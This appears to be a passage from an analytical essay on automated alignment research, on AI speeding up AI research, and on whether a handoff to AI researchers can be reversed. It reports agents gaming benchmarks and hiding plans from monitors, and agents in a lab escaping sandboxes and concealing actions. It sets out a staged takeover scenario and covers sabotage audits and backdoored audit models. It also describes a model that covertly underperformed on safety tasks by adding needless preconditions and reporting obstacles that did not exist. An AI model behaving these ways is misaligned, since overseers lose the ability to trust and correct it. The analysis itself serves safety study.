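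The size of the difference also depends on which numbers are compared. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary for a wider audience, compares 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for humans. The 85% is the average of the agents' best results over several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68% and was much like the agents' winning method. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. The agents added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model wouldn't learn to contradict everything.

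In another test, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 didn't, and the two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on such problems. But the agents needed little help from the 28 researchers partly because they had all read a survey of human research and relied on it. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique.

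### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

If each generation of AI is to align the next, weaker systems will have to improve stronger ones. Chen and colleagues tried using Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 158 on an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Sonnet 5 could only write or collect training data, not invent new training methods.

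The automated researcher tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, about nine tenths of the 72% closed by the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

That figure is misleading as a measure of alignment research, because the normal procedure has to prepare a model for far more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve scores on the same Petri audit that produced the 65%, so the 65% could overstate the progress. The researchers rejected solutions that made the model more likely to show that it recognised a test, but a judge could only look for signs of this in the conversation. The tests of Mythos Preview suggest that a model may recognise a test far more often than its output shows.

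The experiment is still the closest anyone in this debate has come to testing a step in the chain. It shows that a slightly weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one when people supply the audit and the checks. Because it covers only one small step, it can't show whether errors would accumulate over many generations or whether a weaker model could detect deception by a much stronger one.

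### Cheating, and three ways the approach could fail

Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating and confirmed it in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. These groups overlap. None of the 39 became a final result, and only one, a lucky repeat, reached the top three for its failure.

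The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down what it is doing, but expects that later models may not. The low rate also comes from an environment whose designers knew how earlier agents had cheated. Wen and colleagues did not have that knowledge and were surprised each time an agent cheated.

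Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which automated work of this kind could fail:

- **Unknown or rare failures.** If a failure is new or very rare, nobody has a benchmark for it, so agents have nothing to improve. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have, using the history of earlier generations.
- **Slow feedback.** An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes thirty minutes. Some failures may only appear when a model works for days, and alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.
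- **Cheating by the researcher.** These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A system more intent on a high score could manipulate the tests or select the runs that made it look good. They propose stronger monitoring and training agents to reason more openly.

The paper's claims also became narrower after the first version, which was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and calls the failures "Well-characterized". The first version said that the methods preserved the models' general abilities, while the later one says they "largely" preserved them. The first version also said that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The later version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks", which is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks and AI judges score some of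 them.

### Work by other groups

Independent groups have started to build on these experiments, but so far to test other questions. *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026) puts two agents in Wen's environment to study how one can influence the other. They can't talk directly, so an agent can only choose which findings to post and make its own approach look promising. The study isn't a replication, since it uses stored scores because the research results aren't its subject. But it points to a weakness in both Anthropic experiments, where agents also learned from each other's posted findings. An agent that posted misleading findings could send the whole team in the wrong direction.

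*Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) studied how people and agents create benchmarks together and found that humans still play a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen found that human ideas made no difference, but in a different task, where agents had to improve a score rather than decide what to score. Wen and colleagues expect deciding what to score to become the main bottleneck as agents take over proposing and testing ideas, leaving people to design good measures. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents aren't good enough at locating where a piece of research has gamed its score.

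For work without a clear score, the evidence is mainly testimony from people who use these systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often produce extremely misleading outputs on very hard tasks, though its author hasn't seen them tell obvious, deliberate lies. AI reviewers often fail to help, because they are gullible and other AI systems exaggerate what they have done. This is one person's experience rather than a measurement. But Opus 4.6 did very well in Wen's experiment, which suggests that its performance there depended on having a score to check its claims against.

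### What each side can claim

People who expect automation to lead to a solution can point to substantial results. Agents have now made progress at low cost on PGR and automated audits, the two main measures that Leike described in *Alignment is not solved*. With little guidance, they proposed methods, ran the experiments and learned from failures. This counts against the view that AI systems can't do useful alignment research before they are dangerously capable. It also fits Carlsmith's plan to automate empirical research first, although neither experiment tested the next step, which is to use that research to make conceptual work easier to judge.

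Those who see a point of no return can argue that agents exploited weaknesses nobody had foreseen, even on small, well-defined problems, and that an ordinary test on new data failed to expose some of them. People caught the exploits because they could inspect the methods, add checks and try the results elsewhere. After a handoff, they would no longer play a meaningful part in that checking. The results also support Bowkis and colleagues' concern about honest mistakes, because a team that had used only one jailbreak benchmark could have reported excellent progress without anyone cheating.

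We can't use the experiments to decide between these views, because both predict that agents will do well on existing benchmarks. A scheming agent would do well if it recognised the benchmarks, and an honest one could do well while misjudging what they show about its successor. As an invented example, suppose this success was 95% likely if automation leads to a solution and 90% likely if it ends in an irreversible failure. Someone who had thought the two outcomes equally likely should then put the chance of a solution at about 51%.

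The disagreement is about what happens when people can no longer choose the measures or check the results, but people still did both in these two experiments. They picked failures they already understood, decided what counted as success, kept some tests secret and threw out results they didn't trust. Even if agents reached a perfect score on all ten failures under those conditions, it would still be unclear how they would do without people making those choices and checks.

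## Whether alignment research can keep pace, and whether the step can be reversed

Good automated alignment research could still come too late. If AI systems speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, each new generation of AI will arrive with less of the necessary alignment work done. Developers would then have to slow down or put people back in charge of the research, if they still could.

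### Why capabilities research may speed up more

Lermen expects automation to favour capabilities research over alignment research, mainly because capabilities results are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, the best publicly reported score rose from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. He argues that a model can't fake high performance on such tasks but can behave well in an alignment test and differently afterwards. His claim about programming tasks is too strong, since models do cheat on coding tests, but people who use the code soon find out whether it works.

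Some areas of alignment research have benchmarks too. SAEBench, for example, scores a technique for reading a small model's internal workings. But it is hard to define a score for honesty or for not seeking power. Alignment researchers also face conceptual questions that capabilities researchers can mostly ignore, such as what a system should do in an emergency when two people with authority over it give conflicting orders.

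Capabilities research can also produce dangerous skills that nobody intended. Lermen cites an experiment in which researchers trained open models on a more capable model's answers about chemistry. That model had safeguards, but the open models still got better at dangerous chemistry.

A small calculation shows how a difference in what AI systems can do becomes a difference in speed. If they do a share *a* of the work *k* times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole speeds up by a factor of

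1 / ((1 − a) + a/k).

Suppose AI systems work 30 times faster than people and can do 90% of capabilities research but only 60% of alignment research. Capabilities research would then go 7.7 times faster and alignment research 2.4 times faster. In the time capabilities researchers get through ten years of work, alignment researchers would get through about three. Faster AI systems would hardly help, because even infinitely fast ones would speed up alignment research only 2.5 times. Alignment research can catch up only if AI systems learn to do more of it.

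### The reply from cheap thinking

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects the work of keeping AI systems aligned and competent to gain more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities research does. Automation lowers the cost of thinking much faster than the cost of chips, so he hopes alignment will take a smaller share of the effort over time.

For example, suppose that research output is L^α × K^(1−α), where L is the amount of thinking and K is the amount of computing power. Suppose also that α is 0.3 for capabilities research and 0.6 for alignment research, which are again invented numbers. If L grows a hundredfold and K stays the same, capabilities research speeds up by a factor of about 4 and alignment research by a factor of about 16. Alignment research would keep pace even if AI systems increased the useful thinking in alignment research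 only tenfold while increasing it a hundredfold in capabilities research, since 10^0.6 is also about 4.

The two calculations give opposite answers because the first assumes that the tasks AI systems do badly delay everything else, while the second assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for that weakness. The first assumption seems more accurate for choosing benchmarks or judging a whole safety case, since many mediocre judgements don't add up to a good one. Greenblatt's reply therefore becomes much stronger once AI systems can make those judgements well, but by then people will already have got through the period that worries Lermen most.

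### The deference-goodness tax

Greenblatt uses "deference-goodness" to mean improvements that make AI systems more aligned and more effective at jobs such as aligning their successors, beyond what they gain from becoming more capable in general. The "deference-goodness tax" is the effort a developer has to spend on these improvements, as a fraction of the effort needed to reach a given level of capability. The aim is to stay in the Basin of Good Deference, where each generation improves the next.

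If a company needs *c* months to reach the next level and the tax is *t*, it needs *c*(1 + *t*) months to get there safely. If *c* is six months and a less careful rival will reach the same level in nine, the company can take on a tax of up to 50% and still get there no later than the rival. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible if people discover, before the handoff, alignment methods that keep working as systems become more capable. He also thinks it could be far above 100%, and gives the example of ten times the capabilities effort, at which the company would need 66 months.

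Greenblatt expects methods that keep working to turn up eventually, after which alignment would take little extra work, but he thinks the total extra work before then might be substantial. A company can always do less of it by accepting more risk. It may also not know how much is needed, because it is hard to measure whether AI systems are good enough to defer to. Greenblatt warns that this difficulty could lead both humans and AI systems to put their effort in the wrong places.

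For a company in a race, the tax is measured in lead time. Greenblatt's main test case is a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on the chips they already have. The company might need, say, three months of lead to get through this safely. It can start with less, because the AI systems could gain more time along the way by giving their alignment methods to rivals, arguing for new policies, or negotiating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. Greenblatt's estimate of a better than 90% chance of success with about a month's lead, given a good first handoff, relies partly on this extra time.

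That makes the plan harder to reverse. Systems that negotiate with governments and sabotage competitors have a great deal of power outside the laboratory, and a company that later wanted to switch them off would also lose the protection they provide. Greenblatt also says that outside dangers might sometimes justify pushing capabilities past the point where anyone can be confident in the systems' alignment. A company could therefore feel most justified in skipping the tax when it is highest.

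### How much work has to fit into the lead

The argument for an early handoff often includes a rough estimate of the workload. Suppose the nearest rival is three months away from a software-only singularity, and the leading company first has to do research that would take people 25 to 125 years. It then has to work

25 / 0.25 = 100 to 125 / 0.25 = 500

times faster than people do now. Supporters of early handoff think AI systems could manage this. They assume that the systems think 50 times faster than people, that going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 copies adds another factor of 10 to 20, and that working round the clock adds a factor of three. Together these give 1,500 to 3,000. But if people have to follow and check the conceptual work, supporters guess that even good scalable oversight would allow a factor of only about ten.

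The required speed-up depends heavily on both inputs:

| Research left, at human speed | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| 25 years | 300 | 100 | 25 |
| 125 years | 1,500 | 500 | 125 |

Research that people supervise closely could finish the work in time in only one of these nine cases, the one with five years of work left and a one-year lead. But nobody knows how much work is left, and the estimate for oversight is a guess.

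The large multipliers also apply only to thinking, not to experiments. If a model takes a week to train, an AI researcher that thinks 50 times faster still has to wait a week. If 1% of the work is waiting that nobody can shorten, the overall speed-up can't exceed 100 times, however many copies there are. So in many of the table's cases, the work wouldn't finish in time even with an unsupervised handoff, and only a longer lead or a slower rival would help.

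If a company delays the handoff, its present systems may no longer be able to finish the work in time. It then has to train more capable ones, which uses up more of its lead and makes scheming more likely. On the other hand, a disaster after one month is worse than the same disaster after six, because in the extra five months a government might act or the rival might suffer a setback.

### How fast automation is going

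The best-known measurement is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude leads. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes this as work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact level is uncertain, but only very large rating errors could explain the whole rise.

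A large share of the work doesn't imply a large speed-up. If the 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). In September Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Two months later the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The two findings are compatible, since "nearly twice" is below two, but anyone who relies on the September finding is probably underestimating the present speed.

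Acceleration becomes much more dangerous if it can sustain itself. Suppose AI systems make research 10% faster, the resulting progress adds a further gain *f* times as large, and each later gain is again *f* times the one before. The total gain is 10% / (1 − f), which is 20% if f is one half and grows without limit as f approaches 1. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. GovAI thinks preliminary evidence suggests that they could become strong enough to radically accelerate AI progress, even though some tasks are hard to automate and new ideas get harder to find.

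Anthropic might not notice the change in time. In a stock market filing of 2 November, it admitted that it had failed to spot significant accelerations in its own development before they happened and might fail again, according to the Romanian news site Ziare.com (*Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, 2026). It also said that none of its current models had crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

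None of these figures shows how alignment research is doing by comparison. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, believes alignment research is falling behind. As evidence of fast progress in capabilities, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Lermen expects quick gains on scored tasks like this one. Agents have also improved alignment scores quickly, but those scores cover failures that people already understand, and nobody knows what fraction of the whole problem those failures make up.

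### Two companies that stopped

If alignment research falls behind, developers can still wait for it to catch up. In 2026 the two leading companies both showed they could stop at least part of their work.

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it then repaired these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

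On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

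Anthropic postponed training its next model even though no incident had prompted it to. In June it asked AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by then.

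Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are to follow. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that the delay is only partial, since smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

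Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving future models. He would like the law to require 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the promise almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the danger point. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half. Even those figures overstate the delay, because the previous model can go on doing capabilities research during the wait.

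A delay by one company also helps less with the workload estimate than it seems to, because a leader that waits six weeks alone uses up half of a three-month lead. If every company waits six weeks, the deadline moves back, and the required speed-up falls from 100–500 times to 67–333 times.

The pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt training for days or weeks at considerable cost. They are much weaker evidence that a handoff can be reversed, because none had happened. People still chose the research directions and decided when the results were good enough to continue. Even without a handoff, OpenAI used AI agents to find weaknesses in its defences, so a company that has to stop relying on its AI systems may need their help to do so safely.

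### AI systems that resist

Lermen sketches in four stages how a misaligned system could reach the point where nobody can correct or replace it.

1. The system disables its monitors and feeds the staff false data, so they believe that capabilities are advancing more slowly than they are and alignment faster. The staff could still shut down the data centre if they had a switch that the system couldn't reach.
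2. It obtains money, rents servers elsewhere and copies itself to them. People would now have to shut down several data centres.
3. It breaks into other companies' data centres and slows down their AI projects, partly by paying their researchers to leave.
4. It secures its own power supply, uses robots to maintain its hardware and releases a virus that makes a coordinated shutdown less likely. Only here does Lermen call the failure fully unrecoverable.

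Lermen points out that AI systems have already done most of what the first two stages require, though only in isolation. They have mined cryptocurrency, exploited flaws in software-based financial contracts, and copied a model's weights to a new server in controlled tests. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, sees a larger warning in the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. It differed mainly in that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim for full control. He thinks an attempt to overthrow a government could come, and even succeed, as early as 2027.

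The best evidence that the step can be reversed is that OpenAI switched its models off in September and they stayed off until it chose to resume. Its tests also found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. That is the company's own account, and it is less reassuring because METR and Redwood found a way to hide hundreds of actions. The later stages of Lermen's scenario require much more than any system has shown. Lermen says that current models cannot automate the supply chain for robots, and he simply assumes that a future system could take over whole data centres without triggering an alarm.

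People would therefore gradually lose the ability to stop such a system, as the necessary action grew from pressing a switch to cutting off power to a region. The loss might still seem sudden to the company's staff. If the monitors had been showing false data for months, the staff would not learn that their controls no longer worked until they tried to use them.

### Competitors who carry on

A company that is able to stop may still decide that the competitive risk is too great. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If a company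 would lose its whole lead by pausing longer, six weeks may be close to the longest pause it will accept.

Governments could make everyone stop, but they would face serious obstacles. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects an override to be pretty hard even after the Democrats' large gains in November. In an interview for Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, says the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist yet. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitors. But as Zvi explains in *Being Against Handoverism*, that plan needs a cap on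 the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

There is also evidence that competitors can slow down together. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when investors had good reason to dislike it. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, although proposing a limit is much easier than keeping to one. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Some critics doubt that the companies' caution is genuine. On 18 November, before Amodei's announcement, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

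Competition already limits developers, with or without a handoff. It is also the only one of the three obstacles that could shrink, since a law or treaty could restore companies' freedom to stop. Christiano wants to use that possibility early, and thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later.

### Researchers who can't take the work back

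To reverse the step, people would have to stop the AI systems and continue the research themselves. Human researchers may no longer have the skill or the overall understanding of the research to do so.

People could lose their overview of the research very quickly. At 50 times human speed, a single AI researcher does about four years of human work in a month. Suppose a person can understand research in a tenth of the time it would take them to do it, which is an invented but generous figure. Even with one person for every AI researcher, catching up on a month of unsupervised work would then take five months. A six-week pause would be long enough to catch up on about eight days of that work, and OpenAI's 11-day pause would be long enough for about two. If there are many more AI researchers than people, these figures are far too optimistic.

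Anthropic has admitted that it missed past accelerations, which suggests that a company can lose track of how fast the work is moving even when its staff still lead most of it. After a handoff, a company would also have little reason to keep its human researchers in practice if they couldn't compete with its AI systems.

However, people could reverse the handoff without understanding everything the AI systems have done. They could discard that work and return to the last model and results they did understand, though the company would lose the progress it had made since the handoff. People can also regain lost skills if they have enough time, and at present those skills aren't disappearing. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, people led the rest, and the company is adding staff to alignment and monitoring. Amodei says that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for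 Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding, and that even automated alignment research requires caution because people may not be able to trust it.

The longer a company waits to discard the work, the more it loses. After one week, it loses a week of fast research. After six months, it might have to go back several generations while its rivals keep theirs, and it would probably also have to withdraw products and defences that depend on the newer models. As its staff fall further behind, the company needs a longer pause, but its competitors don't allow it any more time. Once it needs a longer pause than they allow, it can still switch its systems off but won't, even if none of them would resist.

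A company may lose the ability to reverse a handoff before or after the handoff itself. A company that keeps its researchers informed, its old models usable and its rivals bound by the same rules might be able to reverse the handoff for months afterward. Another might lose the ability beforehand, while people still officially supervise the research. Either company could lose it without anyone deciding to give it up.

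## What observations would tell the readings apart

Optimists expect automated alignment research to lead to a solution, while pessimists expect handoff to be a point of no return. Both expect good scores on existing benchmarks, so a more useful test is one on which they expect different results. As an invented example, suppose optimists see a 60% chance that reviewers with AI help will soon catch most serious errors in AI research, and pessimists see a 20% chance. Someone who finds the two views equally likely should become 75% confident in the optimists if the reviewers succeed, and 67% confident in the pessimists if they fail. Researchers have proposed several tests of this kind and run some of them. In most, the experimenters know the right answer and the people or systems they are testing don't.

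### Errors planted in research

*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post, suggests giving safety researchers faulty AI research, or a faulty model, without telling them it is faulty. If they miss fairly simple flaws, they probably won't easily find complex ones, even when no AI is scheming. The author doubts that the plan works in its current form but thinks something similar might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a larger version, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

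The closest anyone has come to this is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a study of deliberate sabotage. One researcher carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced twelve sabotaged versions that reached a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five auditors examined these projects one at a time, knowing only that each had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. For each project they had 90 minutes of working time, the code and a log of the work. They could also use AI agents and run their own experiments with unlimited computing power.

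The auditors did little better than chance. If you picked one audit of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project at random, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious 59% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Auditors fully identified a piece of sabotage in 17% of cases, and 16 of the 33 pieces were not even partly identified by anyone. Flags this unreliable are of little use when sabotage is rare. If 1% of projects contained sabotage, only about 1.6% of the projects these auditors flagged would contain any.

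The best AI auditors probably did better, although they couldn't run experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 73% on the same comparison and fully identified 32% of the sabotage. More capable models also tended to identify more of it, which supports the optimists' hope that oversight will improve as the systems it oversees do. But no human or AI identified any of the sabotage that the saboteur had expected to be hardest to catch. That finding rests on only two cases, but a real saboteur could also choose when to act.

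The study had only one saboteur, who already knew the honest results, and auditors with more experience in safety research might have done much better. People can also plant only the kinds of error they can think of, so catching planted errors shows only that reviewers can catch familiar ones. Missing them is more informative, because reviewers who miss errors a human colleague thought of are unlikely to catch mistakes that no human would make.

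### A hidden fault in a model

In another test, people look for a fault in a model rather than in a piece of research. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored, then had four teams search for the objective without knowing what it was. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), which extends the test to many models with different hidden behaviours. Its models also have to avoid readily revealing these behaviours when questioned directly, because otherwise the behaviours would be too easy to find.

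*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 of these models behaved as their makers had described. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only seven passed, and the paper's own search method, which adjusts a limited number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven.

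A method that fails on a third of such models could still succeed on seven out of seven. A more serious problem is that a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. If a team reports no fault in one of the six models that didn't pass the check, it may be right. Nobody knows whether a real model has a fault, so finding nothing could mean that the model is sound or that the method is weak. Pessimists can add that a fault people have installed in a small model may be much easier to find than one that a very capable system is trying to hide.

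### A fault that nobody planted

In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers noticed that their new model GPT-6 Astra did poor work on alignment and safety tasks. It added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher made no progress on a project for days until switching to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

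OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria on the "safety" tasks and 16% on the "capabilities" tasks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both kinds.

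OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing the research, although the behavior looks like what pessimists have warned about. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. When OpenAI excluded every case in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from 6 points to 0.75. The company couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in that reasoning.

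Optimists can point out that people noticed the fault, measured it and made it disappear by subtracting the effect of one training dataset from the model's weights, although they still don't know the cause. Pessimists can answer that the monitors mostly failed to flag the behaviour, as Zvi describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Transformer had already quoted OpenAI's admission that it probably couldn't catch the model if the model tried to hold back covertly. Researchers noticed the fault because they worked with the model every day and could see that a different model did better, and nobody would be in that position after a handoff.

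There is also some evidence that current models don't sabotage safety research deliberately. Shenoy and colleagues cite experiments by Kirk and others, who found no spontaneous sabotage in the models they tested. But some of the models continued sabotage that had begun earlier in the record.

### Questions whose answers the system doesn't know

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing research judgement with the notes, code and meeting records of a project that people finished after a model's training cutoff. AI agents would take over the project partway through, and the experimenters would compare their work with that of the human researchers. This is closer to real research than a benchmark, because the agents have to decide what to do next. Kirgis and colleagues ran a small study along these lines, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the questions behind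 two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results.

Clymer proposes a more ambitious test in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*. Developers would withhold everything written after 2020 from a model's training data, then check whether the model forecast later events better than people could and whether it discovered the key results of major research fields, including alignment research. Clymer imagines an agent that also gives him a long list of his mistakes, each of which he recognises as soon as he hears it. At that point, he writes, he would no longer worry about sloppy research, only about whether the agents were trustworthy.

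That worry would be justified, since a schemer could pass the test too. A reader of the essay also pointed out that the agent mustn't be able to tell original research from work that people already know how to grade, and that withholding enough knowledge to ensure this might severely weaken it as a researcher. The test also covers only discoveries that people eventually recognised as good, so it can't show how an agent would handle a question on which the whole field is wrong.

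Nobody in this debate reports having run the full test, but Shenoy and colleagues ran a smaller, similar one. Before six of their safety experiments, safety researchers predicted the answers to the main questions, and about 40% of their predictions were fully correct. Ten AI models scored between 34% and 47%. The models therefore predicted about as well as the researchers, but neither did well. This makes sabotage harder to spot, because a surprising result is only weak evidence that something is wrong.

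Bowkis and colleagues also want to test whether agents can combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other, by having them forecast events with common causes. Suppose an agent gives each of two neighbouring farms a 10% chance of a failed harvest and concludes that both will fail 1% of the time. Over 1,000 such pairs, it expects ten double failures. If 50 happen, its forecasts for single farms may still be accurate, but it has overlooked the weather they share. An agent that makes this mistake about harvests shouldn't be writing safety assessments. An agent that avoids it may still make it when assessing alignment research, because people have long records of harvests and know what causes them to fail together, but have no such record of alignment studies that turned out to share a false assumption.

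### Non-experts judging experts

People may eventually have to judge research done by AI systems that know far more than they do. Experimenters can imitate this by choosing work that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't. Non-experts then judge the work with AI help, and the experts' verdict serves as the right answer. As in weak-to-strong supervision, the score is the share of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts that the AI help closes.

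The OpenAI experiment in which AI criticism helped people find 50% more flaws used a task they could have done without help. The sabotage study is a harder test, and its results are discouraging. Every auditor received two reports on the project by Claude Opus 4.8. With half credit for partial answers, the auditors still scored only 22% for finding the sabotage, while Fable 5.1 working without people scored 37%. More reviewers would help, since all the audits of a project together contained 47% of the correct answers, but someone would still have had to separate those from the wrong ones.

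An experiment like this should sometimes include an AI assistant that argues for the wrong answer. Otherwise, non-experts could score well just by believing whatever an honest assistant tells them. The experiment also requires experts who know the answer. If the experts share a mistake, non-experts who repeat it will count as correct. For research beyond the best human experts, nobody could identify the right answer.

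The table shows roughly what each side should expect from the tests and what researchers have found.

| Test | Optimists expect | Pessimists expect | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors planted in research | AI auditors will learn to catch nearly all serious errors | Errors will get harder to catch at least as fast as auditors improve | Human auditors did little better than chance; Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the sabotage |
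| Hidden fault in an altered model | Search methods will keep working on more capable models | They will find faults that people install, but not ones a capable system hides | Three of four teams succeeded in 2025; a 2026 method worked on all seven suitable models |
| Continuing finished projects | Agents will choose directions as well as top researchers | Agents will run experiments well but misjudge what they mean | In one small study, the original authors rejected both results |
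| Withheld events and discoveries | Agents will rediscover conceptual advances as well as experimental ones | Any agent able to do so will already be dangerous | No full test; AI models predicted experiments about as well as researchers did |
| Correlated events | Agents can learn to combine evidence correctly | Skill with ordinary events won't carry over to safety evidence | Still a proposal |
| Non-experts with AI help | Help will close most of the gap to experts | Help will make people more confident but not more accurate | Good results on an easy task, poor ones in the sabotage audits |

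### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and models recognise tests more and more often. Anthropic's newest figure comes from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, investigators found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company doesn't report how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to discount its good results.

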